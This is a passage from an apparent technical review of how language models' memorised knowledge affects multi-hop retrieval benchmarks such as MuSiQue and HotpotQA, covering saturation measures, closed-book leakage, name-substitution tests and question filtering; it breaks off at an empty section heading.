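If a model can answer half of a benchmark's questions from memory, those questions add the same amount to its score whichever search system it uses. This weakens comparisons of retrieval methods, though how much depends on what is being compared. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that such benchmarks "cannot meaningfully distinguish RAG systems". If they are right, rising closed-book scores have made most published comparisons of retrieval methods uninformative.

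### Saturation and discriminative power

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the highest attainable score that the differences between them are mostly noise. It has lost discriminative power when it no longer separates systems that differ in the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark can have either problem without the other.

*SupportChain* (2026) compares three search methods using the same small reader. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a single search scored 50.6 EM, IRCoT 54.1 and HippoRAG 2 64.9, so the methods clearly differ. On HotpotQA they scored 62.6, 63.3 and 62.6, in the same order, which is too close to tell them apart. HotpotQA was not saturated, since a stronger reader with another search system has reached 71.0.

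MuSiQue is close to saturated as a reading test for strong models, but it can still separate retrieval systems by more than 20 points when they share a reader. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three 2026 models 790 MuSiQue questions, each with all its paragraphs. The models averaged 87.4% and were 2.6 points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder, rebuilt version of the same questions, they were 15.0 points apart.

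Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, combine the two ideas in a stricter definition. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They call it stagnation if the top models are indistinguishable but could still improve. Reaching human level is not enough for saturation, because models that all match people may still differ from one another.

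To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best model and the *k*-th best by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *sₖ*) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues normally use the top five models. They calculate the standard error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For Tao and colleagues' three models, this method gives an index of about 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 790 questions in the calculation gives about 0.09, which counts as low.

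Akhtar and colleagues found nearly half of 60 benchmarks to be saturated, but this count depends on the same choice. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order stayed roughly the same, so the order is more reliable than the count. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the test answers private seemed to make little difference, though only four of the 60 had private tests.

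### How high MuSiQue scores can go

Trivedi and colleagues estimated human performance on MuSiQue by having three crowd workers answer each of 125 questions with all twenty paragraphs available. They report three F1 figures:

| Figure | F1 | How they calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | 78.0 | The workers' most frequent answer, compared with the reference |
| Upper bound | 88.6 | Whichever worker's answer matched the reference best |
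| Agreement | 84.1 | One worker's answer, compared with the other two |

The human score has a margin of error of about 7 points because the sample is small. The upper bound is the score people would get if someone who knew the reference answer could choose among three attempts, so it is not a true limit either.

Errors in the dataset also limit scores. *ConRAG* reports that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) have at least one link in their chain that the gold documents do not support. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used a judge model to check individual hops. When the search had found a hop's gold paragraph, the judge still marked the retrieved text as not answering the hop 18.3% of the time. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the judge was stricter than human annotators in most of the cases where they disagreed.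 Kim and colleagues examined 100 queries that their system could not answer from the retrieved passages and attributed 14 to annotation errors. Because these were difficult cases, that rate does not apply to the whole dataset.

When a gold paragraph lacks the needed fact, a better retriever usually cannot help. Mo and colleagues searched the rest of the corpus for the missing facts and found almost none of them. Some questions can therefore be given the reference answer only by a model that already remembers the missing fact, so memory affects the highest MuSiQue scores as well as the lowest.

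Strong models that have the right documents now answer MuSiQue questions about as well as the crowd workers did. The leading models that Sánchez and colleagues tested with the gold passages scored between 74.5 and 78.6 F1, about the same as the human score. The best search system that Ming and colleagues tested reached 73.9. Tao and colleagues' average of 87.4% is accuracy, not F1, so it cannot be compared directly with the human figures.

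### How memory shrinks a difference

Liu and colleagues propose two measures for judging a retrieval benchmark. The first is the closed-book score, which they call "leakage error" and want to be low. They subtract it from the gold-document score to get "answerability accuracy", which they want to be high because it shows how much the right documents can add. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, leakage error is 50.0 points and answerability accuracy is 33.8 points.

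One argument is that a model's memory hides differences between retrievers. A strong model can answer many of a benchmark's questions without documents, so it gets those questions right whichever retriever it uses. The retrievers can therefore differ only on the remaining questions, and the difference in the overall score is smaller than the difference on the remaining questions alone.

Suppose a reader can answer a share *c* of the questions from memory and, with a given retriever, answers a share *r* of the rest. Its score is then

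*S* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

For two retrievers A and B with the same reader, *c* cancels out of the comparison:

*S*_A − *S*_B = (1 − *c*) × (*r*_A − *r*_B).

A 10-point difference in *r* appears as 9.5 points when *c* is 0.05, about the level of MuSiQue's closed-book score in 2021. When *c* is 0.46, about GLM-5.1's level in 2026, it appears as 5.4 points. The better retriever still scores higher, but the smaller gap is harder to detect.

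The usual way to compare two retrievers is to test them on the same questions, so that only the questions where exactly one of them succeeds affect the result. Let *d* be the share of such questions among those the reader cannot answer from memory, and let Δ be the difference in *r*. Over *n* questions, the expected difference in score is (1 − *c*)Δ, and its standard error is about √((1 − *c*)*d*/*n*). For the difference to reach the usual 95% threshold, *n* must be at least

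1.96² × *d* / ((1 − *c*) × Δ²).

The number of questions needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*). The table assumes a 10-point difference in *r* and a *d* of 0.3.

| Share answered from memory | Visible difference (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 121 |
| 0.46 | 5.4 | 213 |
| 0.64 | 3.6 | 320 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1,152 |

In each row, the reader cannot answer about 115 of the questions from memory. As *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.46, a benchmark needs about 1.8 times as many questions. This is inconvenient, but the usual sample of 1,000 MuSiQue questions is still large enough to detect a difference of this size.

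The second measure of Liu and colleagues also has a use that they don't spell out. Suppose a retriever finds all the needed evidence for a share *f* of the questions. On those, the reader achieves its gold-document score *G*, and on the others it gets only what it knows from memory. Then

*S* = *c* + *f* × (*G* − *c*).

Answerability accuracy, *G* − *c*, is therefore the rate at which better retrieval raises the score. If a better retriever finds complete evidence for another 10% of the HotpotQA questions, GPT-5's score should rise by 3.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 4.7. This measure is more informative than the closed-book score because it also falls when a reader model cannot use the documents it receives.

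A retrieval system can beat the gold-document score. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven models averaged 69.1% on chemistry questions when given the gold passages, but 80.9% when they searched step by step. Much of the gap comes from the extra reasoning that a step-by-step search encourages. GPT-4o scored 56.3% with the gold passages, 78.1% when also told to reason step by step, and 82.0% with the search. A tester should therefore measure *G* with the same kind of prompt that the retrieval system uses.

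### Does retrieval leave remembered answers alone?

The formula does not account for retrieved passages that mislead a model into changing an answer it already knew. Astaraki and colleagues counted the questions that each model answered correctly without documents but got wrong after searching. On average, the models lost 6.7% of their correct answers this way, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation, because a model will sometimes answer the same question differently even without new documents.

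If *h* is the share of known answers that retrieval spoils, the score becomes

*S* = *c* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

When *c* is 0.46, a 6.7% loss lowers the score by about 3 points. A retriever that returns misleading passages should spoil more answers than one that returns good passages, and then the known questions would also help distinguish the two. If every retriever spoiled the same share, the loss would not affect their comparison.

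Astaraki and colleagues used only one search method, so their results do not show how much *h* varies between retrievers. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it can vary a lot. On new questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the style of HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18% without documents. With OG-RAG, which organizes documents using categories defined by experts, it scored 7%, so it must have lost more than half of the answers it knew. With HippoRAG, it scored 61%, so the reader's memory did not hide the difference between the two systems.

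Even when a model needs documents to answer a question, it may have memorized one of the facts in the chain. As noted in the earlier comparison of closed-book scores, GPT-5 often supplied bridge entities that Kim and colleagues' search had not found. This further reduces the score differences between retrievers, because a poor retriever misses more facts that the model can supply from memory.

Suppose retriever A finds both needed passages for 60% of the remaining questions, retriever B does so for 40%, and each finds one passage for the others. If the reader supplies nothing from memory, the difference is 20 points. If it can supply the missing fact half of the time, A reaches 80% and B 70%, and the difference falls to 10 points. In general, if the reader fills a gap with probability *m*, the difference in *r* is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − *m*.

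Tao and colleagues removed the evidence for one hop of each MuSiQue question at a time, leaving the rest of the text in place, and average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 65.4%. Removing a similar amount of background text had almost no effect. Under these conditions, a retriever that missed one gold passage on an additional 10% of the questions would lose only about 2 points of accuracy. When the models still answered correctly without the evidence, they may have recalled the missing fact, found it elsewhere in the text, or guessed from what remained. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

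The closed-book score is therefore only a rough estimate of how much the reader model's memory shrinks the score gap between retrievers. The estimate is too low when retrievers often find part of the evidence, and too high when a poor retriever's passages lead the model to wrong answers.

### What happens to real retrieval systems

Liu and colleagues tested their argument by comparing four retrieval systems on original and rewritten questions. Their method, SeedRG, replaces the names in a question and its documents so that a model cannot answer from memory. The systems were HippoRAG, OG-RAG, GraphRAG (which builds a graph of the facts in the corpus) and an ordinary similarity search. Liu and colleagues report that on the original HotpotQA "all systems cluster within 3% accuracy", while the rewritten questions spread them out by 10 to 18 points.

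Their full results support this claim for only one of the three readers. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the four systems. It calls the dataset WikiHop, as their own tables do, although the data may be from 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Gap in points | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original | 2.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| HotpotQA, rewritten | 17.6 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
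| WikiHop, original | 18.6 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| WikiHop, rewritten | 10.0 | 8.5 | 14.3 |

Rewriting increased the gap with every reader on HotpotQA, though only slightly with Claude, and reduced it with every reader on WikiHop. In Liu and colleagues' tables, HippoRAG beats OG-RAG and GraphRAG on both original datasets with all three readers, although they write that its lead is not observable on the original benchmarks.

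The size of the changes is also hard to explain by memorization alone. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, *G* − *c* rose from 33.8 points on the original questions to 41.8 on the rewritten ones. If the retrievers had found the same evidence as before, the gap between them should have grown by about a quarter, but it grew more than sixfold. On WikiHop, *G* − *c* more than doubled, yet the gap between retrievers shrank by almost half. The rewriting may have changed how hard the documents were to find or to read.

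Chance is another likely cause, because the HotpotQA set has only 74 questions and the WikiHop set 70. With GPT-5, the 2.7-point gap on the original HotpotQA is a difference of two questions. If four equally good systems each scored about 40% on separate samples of 74 questions, the best and worst would differ by about 12 points by chance alone. The difference due to chance should be smaller here because all the systems answered the same questions, but it could still account for much of the 10-point gap on the rewritten WikiHop. However, Liu and colleagues created the rewritten WikiHop set four times and report that, with GPT-5, the same systems ranked best and worst each time.

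Ming and colleagues' larger test, with 500 questions per dataset, gives clearer evidence. They used GLM-5.1 as the reader for six existing retrieval methods and for their own system, LLM-Wiki, which rewrites the corpus as linked pages that the model can search and browse.

| F1 with GLM-5.1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 55.1 | 63.8 | 45.6 |
| Worst retrieval system | 71.7 | 70.7 | 52.2 |
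| Best retrieval system | 83.9 | 91.1 | 73.9 |
| Gap between best and worst | 12.2 | 20.4 | 21.7 |

Even with a reader model that can answer many of the questions from memory, the best and worst systems differ by almost 22 points on MuSiQue. LLM-Wiki scores highest on all three datasets, but some of its lead may come from extra computation, since the model can make up to 15 search or reading calls per question. Without LLM-Wiki, the MuSiQue gap is still 13.7 points, from 52.2 for RAPTOR, which searches a tree of summaries, to 65.9 for LightRAG, which uses an index of entities and topics.

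Solving the formula for *r* gives *r* = (*S* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which undoes the compression. If we treat F1 as the share of questions answered, RAPTOR answered about 12% of the questions that GLM-5.1 could not answer from memory, and LLM-Wiki answered 52%. Their scores of 52.2 and 73.9 make this difference look much smaller. These estimates are rough because they ignore spoiled answers.

The closed-book score does not predict which dataset separates the systems best. GLM-5.1 answers a larger share of questions correctly without retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA, yet the gap between systems is also larger on 2WikiMultihopQA. A better explanation is that evidence for HotpotQA questions is easy to find. In Kim and colleagues' tests on small corpora, a single search with a strong retriever had a Recall@5 of 94.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 76.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 69.7% on MuSiQue.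 A better retriever can therefore find little additional evidence on HotpotQA, even if the reader model cannot answer any of the questions from memory.

The size of the corpus can also affect how far apart systems score. Kim and colleagues compared their own method, Hi-Q, with PropRAG, which searches a graph of short factual statements. On MuSiQue, Hi-Q led by 5.0 F1 points when the systems searched the usual 11,656 passages and by 12.0 points when they searched 139,416. For memorization alone to shrink a 12-point lead to 5 points, the systems would have to answer 58% of the questions from memory. Hi-Q's lead over IRCoT, however, barely changed with the larger corpus, rising from 14.8 to 15.7 points.

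### Using a weaker reader on purpose

Kim and colleagues limited the effect of memory by keeping GPT-4o-mini as the reader for every system in their main comparison. GPT-5 scores 25.0 EM closed-book and GPT-4o-mini scores 13.1, so a 10-point difference in *r* appears as 7.5 points with GPT-5 and 8.7 with GPT-4o-mini. As the weaker reader, GPT-4o-mini should also fill fewer gaps in the retrieved evidence.

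To check whether Hi-Q was answering from memory, Kim and colleagues required it to support each answer with an annotated gold document. On 634 MuSiQue questions with reliable annotations, its score barely changed, from 47.5 to 47.6 EM, so Hi-Q apparently relies little on memory with this reader. They did not repeat the check for the competing systems. They argue that memory should affect all the methods similarly because the reader is the same, but methods that retrieve less complete evidence could benefit more from memory.

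A weak reader may fail even when it receives the right documents, so the useful quantity is again *G* − *c*. In Krishna and colleagues' FRAMES results, the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 40.2 points from the gold documents and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 32.1, so Flash would be the better reader for comparing retrievers. A much weaker reader that scored 5% from memory and 30% with the gold documents would gain only 25 points and would hide more of the difference between retrievers than Pro does. The best choice is a reader that knows few of the answers but understands the documents well.

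A single reader can also give a misleading ranking. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison on the small corpora with two other readers.

| Average EM on the three datasets | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Q | 57.9 | 60.2 | 58.3 |
| PropRAG | 52.3 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| IRCoT | 44.2 | 53.2 | 50.0 |

Hi-Q beats PropRAG and IRCoT with every reader, but its lead over PropRAG ranges from 3.6 to 11.0 points. PropRAG beats IRCoT with two of the readers and loses to it with the third. The results may vary because IRCoT and Hi-Q also use the reader to write their search queries, so changing the reader changes the retrieval too. A test with GPT-4o-mini therefore may not show which system works best with a current flagship model.

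### Which comparisons are damaged

Memory distorts a comparison most when the systems use different readers, because *c* no longer cancels out. Suppose two retrieval systems are equally good, and each lets its reader answer 30% of the questions the reader could not answer from memory. With the closed-book F1 scores that Kim and colleagues measured on MuSiQue, the system with GPT-4o-mini would score about 45 and the one with GPT-5 about 56. This 11-point difference is as large as the one they found between a single search and Hi-Q when both used GPT-4o-mini. A paper that tests a new retriever with a newer model and copies the older systems' scores from earlier papers could therefore report a large improvement even if its retriever is no better.

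Comparisons between strong readers that all receive the gold documents are also weak, but mainly because MuSiQue is close to saturated as a reading test. Differences of two or three points are too small to rank these readers without many more questions.

Comparisons between retrievers that share a reader and a corpus have lost much less diagnostic value. The reader's memory narrows the differences and makes them harder to interpret when only part of the evidence is retrieved, but large differences remain visible. With 1,000 MuSiQue questions and the larger corpus, the 95% confidence interval for Hi-Q's 12-point lead over PropRAG runs from 9.4 to 14.6 points. A lead of one or two points on a few hundred questions is much less convincing, especially if the reader can answer nearly half of them without documents.

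## Replacing the names: does a correct answer show reasoning over the text?

When a model has the right documents, its correct answer may come from the text, from memory or from both. The substitution test tries to separate these sources by replacing the real names and dates in a question and its documents with invented ones, keeping the structure the same, and comparing the scores. The Namibia question could become "Who succeeded the first President of Veldoria?", with one paragraph naming Taren Moluk as the first president and another naming Josen Hakavi as his successor. The two hops are the same, but no model can have memorized the answer. If the score falls, memory was probably helping with the real version, unless the rewriting otherwise made the question harder.

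*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of replacing names to Hermann et al. (2015), who hid names when training early reading systems.

Memory can help a model answer correctly in two ways. In a direct shortcut, the model ignores the text and states the answer it remembers, so the question does not test reading. In a familiarity effect, the model still reasons over the text but follows it more easily because it knows the names. Its score then overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar material, such as a company's internal documents.

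### An early comparison with different questions

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They translated the edited passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, checked them by hand, and used a model to write a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage. For comparison, they took 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

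GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on HotpotQA, 59.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3 on MuSiQue. On the invented questions, it scored 53.1 for two hops, 44.5 for three and 42.3 for four. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) object in *MemoReason* that the real and invented questions were different sets, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. GPT-4's scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue support the objection, since they differ by 12.6 points even though both datasets are about real entities.

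Wu and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using 300 passages from HotpotQA and testing models after each stage of rewriting.

| EM | Original passages | Names and key words replaced | Also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 |

The facts are already invented in the middle column, so memory cannot explain the further drop of 2 to 3 points in the last one. Rewriting evidently lowers scores by itself, and it may also explain part of the first drop, since the first stage already produces awkward wording, such as a passage saying that a film director "commenced his helming genesis in 2007". The comparison also still involves newly written questions, so it only weakens the objection.

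Using invented names does not ensure that a model follows every hop either. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of Wu and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly, including 8.0% for which it got at least one hop wrong when they asked the hops separately. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, while others suggest the disconnected reasoning that MuSiQue was designed to prevent. A correct answer about invented people shows that the model used the text, but not that it used all the necessary parts.

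### The same questions with new names

Tighidet and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched questions by turning each real document into a template. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions for each, for 1,200 in total. The questions cover four types: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inference. For each type, one question has an answer that changes with the names and numbers, one has an answer that stays the same, and one asks for something not in the document, so the model should decline to answer.

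They then made ten invented variants of every document, using rules to keep each variant consistent. For example, if a text mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and new numbers stay within a range around the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names. Human reviewers spent about 200 hours on the annotation and had to correct almost half of the drafted questions and answers.

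The first three columns below cover all 1,200 tasks. The last column covers only reasoning questions (all types except finding a stated fact) whose answers change.

| | Real (%) | Invented (%) | Change, all tasks | Change, reasoning with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −3.4 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
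| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −3.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −2.7 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −1.4 | −6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −5.3 | −8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −2.8 | −7.8 |

All nine models did worse on reasoning questions with changed answers, and every drop is statistically significant. The overall drops are smaller because two thirds of the tasks have answers that stay the same or are missing from the document, and on those most models did about as well with invented names as with the original ones. Accuracy fell most on inference questions with changed answers, by 7 to 16 points. It fell for all nine models even when they only had to find a stated fact, though three of those drops could be due to chance.

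Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% with real names to 7.7% with invented ones. Of the tasks it got right with real names, it got only 5.5% wrong with invented ones, so it can find most answers without help from memory when it has the right document. This may not hold for MuSiQue, because each MemoReason task uses one short document, while MuSiQue requires the model to connect facts from several paragraphs.

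Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers stay the same, changing only the names or only the numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when the names changed, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when the numbers and dates changed, so odd-looking names are not the whole explanation. The researchers also checked whether OLMo-3-7B-Think lost more on documents whose names were common in its training data. They found no clear relationship, so calling the effect "familiarity" does not explain how it works.

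### Do models state the remembered answer?

If a model relies on direct recall, it should sometimes answer a question about an invented document with the fact from the real one. Tighidet and colleagues looked for this among the wrong answers to reasoning questions and found it at rates of only 1.0% to 3.2%. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors.

These percentages probably understate how many of the wrong answers were copied from memory. In a follow-up test, the researchers calculate the rate for each question and average over all the questions, counting those with no wrong answers as zero. The main results seem to use the same method, because one reported rate is 1.0% for 41 failures, and 1.0% of 41 is less than half an answer. If so, Claude's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions corresponds to about six questions, each with between one and ten copied answers. That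 makes 6 to 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 2% to 19%, so copying explains only a minority of the failures even at the upper limit.

The low rate also has a simple explanation that does not depend on how models treat real documents. A question about Veldoria contains nothing that would prompt a model to recall Hifikepunye Pohamba. The measure covers only failures on invented text, so it misses every case in which a model ignored a real document and answered correctly from memory.

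The follow-up test largely deals with this problem. It keeps the real names and changes only the numbers and dates, so the names can still prompt a model to recall an answer that is now wrong. Across four models, the rates were still only 2.0% to 3.2%. Claude's rate corresponds to at most about 28% of its 307 wrong answers.

This result counts against the plausible account that a model reads first and uses memory only when reading fails. On the reasoning questions with changed answers, Claude failed 10.8% of the invented tasks and scored 7.8 points lower on them than on the real ones. To produce that difference, memory would have had to supply the correct answer in about 72% of the cases where reading failed. Claude should then have given the real answer in about the same share of its failures when the names stayed real.

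A model could still recall part of an answer. Suppose an altered document gives 1938 as the year a country gained independence and 1949 as the year it formed its council, and the question is how many years passed between the two. A model that recalls the real independence year, 1945, but takes 1949 from the document will answer 4 instead of 11. If the real answer is neither 4 nor 11, the error will not count as a shortcut, even though memory caused it.

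Tighidet and colleagues also always supplied the document, so their results do not show how many questions the models could have answered without it. A model can have a low shortcut rate and still get a high closed-book score. The low rate suggests that models usually read the right text when they have it, but it does not show what they do when a retriever fails to find that text.

### Automatic rewriting of multi-hop questions

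SeedRG, a method by Liu and colleagues, replaces the entities in multi-hop benchmarks without human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini first turns each question and its documents into graphs of entities and relations. It then replaces every entity in the question, documents and answer with an invented one of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh.

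The program then checks that the new graphs have the same structure as the old ones and that a model fails to answer the new question in three attempts without documents. If either condition is not met, the program tries other replacements.

Liu and colleagues say that this preserves the difficulty of the questions. They found that rearranging the relations in a rewritten document lowered accuracy, while keeping them the same did not. This shows that structure affects difficulty, but it doesn't show that questions with the same structure are equally hard. A more direct test is to give a model the gold documents and compare its scores before and after rewriting. In this test, GPT-5's score on HotpotQA fell from 83.8% to 43.2%.

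Some of this fall is expected, because the model can no longer rely on remembered answers. Applying the earlier correction for remembered answers to the gold-document score *G* gives an expected score without memory of (*G* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the closed-book score. This correction assumes that the model remembers the same share of answers among the questions it cannot answer from the text as it does among all questions.

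| Accuracy with gold documents (%) | Original | Expected without memory | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 43.2 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2 | 87.4 | 73.0 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.1 | 72.6 | 51.4 |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 82.9 | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 | 69.0 | 57.1 |

On WikiHop, no longer being able to answer from memory could explain GPT-5's whole drop, and the other two models scored close enough to the expected level that chance could explain much of the difference. On HotpotQA, all three models scored at least 14 points below the expected level, which is more than the margin of error for 74 questions. Memory could explain GPT-5's drop there only if it had supplied 71% of the answers the model could not get from the text, but GPT-5 can answer only 50% of the questions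 overall from memory. The rewriting therefore probably made the HotpotQA questions harder.

The program that replaced the names may have broken some of the questions. If it replaces a person's full name but misses a nickname later in the text, for instance, the reader can no longer tell that both refer to the same person. MemoReason's reviewers made many corrections, which suggests that automatic drafts often contain mistakes. But Claude answered 73% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions correctly, so at most about 27% can be impossible to answer. GPT-5 failed 57%, which is more than broken questions alone can explain.

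*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier findings that models follow a fluent text about 96% of the time even when it contradicts what they know, but that clumsily replacing names makes a text seem implausible. GPT-5 may therefore have declined to answer from texts that seemed odd. Scoring could also have contributed, because a strict comparison would reject the invented answer "Raimonds Bērziņš" if it were written without the accents. Testers could distinguish these explanations by reading GPT-5's wrong answers and having people answer the rewritten questions.

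Liu and colleagues also claim that SeedRG reduces closed-book accuracy by at least 78%, but not all of their results for individual models support this. QASC, the third dataset, is multiple choice.

| Reduction in closed-book accuracy (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97 | 71 | 87 |
| WikiHop | 82 | 67 | 86 |
| QASC | 81 | 79 | 79 |

The claim holds for the three models' average on each dataset, but not for Claude on HotpotQA or WikiHop, where Claude still answered about 13% of the rewritten questions without documents. Those answers may have been guesses, or some of the "invented" names may belong to real people or places. SeedRG's filter, like MuSiQue's, covers only the model used to run it.

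*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) applied substitution to MuSiQue itself. It kept the original questions, including any real names, but changed the answers to the hops. In the Namibia example, the question would stay the same, but the documents would name invented presidents. With the gold documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's EM fell from 59.1 to 50.9, and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 35.0 to 24.8. These drops are larger than most in MemoReason, but the texts now contradict what the tested models may have learned, and a language model rewrote them. Familiarity, direct shortcuts and faulty rewriting could all contribute to the drops.

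This design is well suited to detecting shortcuts because the real names are still in the question. A model that answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba" when the documents name someone else has clearly answered from memory. Testers would need to count such answers separately from other errors and use believable replacements. *LastingBench* (2025), which rewrites key evidence in all three multi-hop datasets, gives the example of changing "Dubai" to "Mars", which a model might reasonably reject.

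### Telling a model to use only the documents

A much simpler control is to tell the model not to use its memory, and many of these experiments already do. The MemoReason prompt includes the instruction "Use only the document. Do not use outside knowledge", yet accuracy still fell for all nine models when the names changed. Such an instruction may stop a model from stating a remembered answer, but the original names are still familiar to it.

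Instructions strongly affect whether models answer from memory. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. One prompt told the models to use only the facts provided, and the other also allowed them to use their own knowledge.

| F1 | Only the provided facts | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
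| No facts provided | 3.5 | 29.9 |
| Unrelated facts provided | 0.5 | 23.1 |

In Canedo's experiment, models told to use only the provided facts almost never gave a correct answer from memory. But a model can easily detect that the facts are absent or about something else. The experiment does not test a harder case that is common in retrieval, where only part of the evidence is returned and a model may fill the gap from memory without detecting it.

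Research on forecasting also gives reasons for doubt. To test forecasts of past events, researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 470 questions and found that it does not work. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports more mixed results. Ignoring a known outcome is a different task from answering from a document, but both require a model not to use what it already knows.

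The same instruction can make a closed-book test meaningless. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0% and 1.8% on MuSiQue without documents. The paper concludes that the models rely on the documents and not on memorized knowledge. But the prompt forbids answers from memory, so a model that had memorized every answer would still score zero if it followed the prompt. The result shows that the models followed the instruction when they had no documents, but it doesn't measure how much they had memorized.

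A comparison can also produce a false result if its two conditions use different instructions. Canedo at first told models that were given facts to use only those facts, but used a different prompt for models given none. Providing facts then appeared to lower accuracy on questions with three or four hops. When both conditions used the same strict prompt, the facts helped on questions with up to three hops, and the result for four was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding.

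A closed-book test should allow the model to answer from memory, because it is meant to measure how much the model knows. The test with documents should allow this too, so that comparing the two scores measures how much the documents add. A separate run that forbids the use of memory can measure how well the model follows that instruction, but it cannot replace the closed-book score.

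## Filtered, dated and invented questions as replacements

Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training is unreliable, so several research groups have tried to use questions that it cannot answer from that training. Some drop the questions that current models answer without documents, some ask only about recent facts, and some invent the facts. Each method assumes that models have not learned certain facts, and that assumption eventually fails. A new model may answer the questions that passed the filter, a model trained on later data may have learned the recent facts, and invented facts can be learned once the document containing them enters a training corpus.

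### Dropping the questions that models already answer

In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from fictional criminal, medical and financial investigations. They first gave each question to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without its case file, and dropped it if at least two models answered correctly. This removed 190 questions (12%) and left 1,414.

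No model can remember a fictional investigation, so the filter must have removed questions that models could guess. Nearly half of the questions are multiple choice, and if three models each pick at random from six options, at least two will be right about 7% of the time. The filter may also miss some guessable questions, because the closed-book prompt tells models to abstain unless they are confident.

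The two-of-three rule is weaker on real facts. If each model answers a question correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the rule drops the question with probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³.

When *q* is 0.3, this is 22%, so nearly four in five such questions stay in the benchmark. A question also stays if GPT-5.1 always answers it correctly and the other two models never do. Later models are likely to be able to answer the questions that the strongest of the three can, and the rule is least effective at removing those.

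*ChainCheck* applies a closed-book filter to MuSiQue itself and tests whether a model can distinguish a complete set of passages from one with a broken chain. The filter uses only Qwen3.8-27B, and the paper acknowledges that filtering "reduces but does not eliminate" the use of memory. As with MuSiQue's original filter, the remaining questions may be easier for other models, including the Llama and Gemma models the paper also tests.

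### What a filter leaves behind

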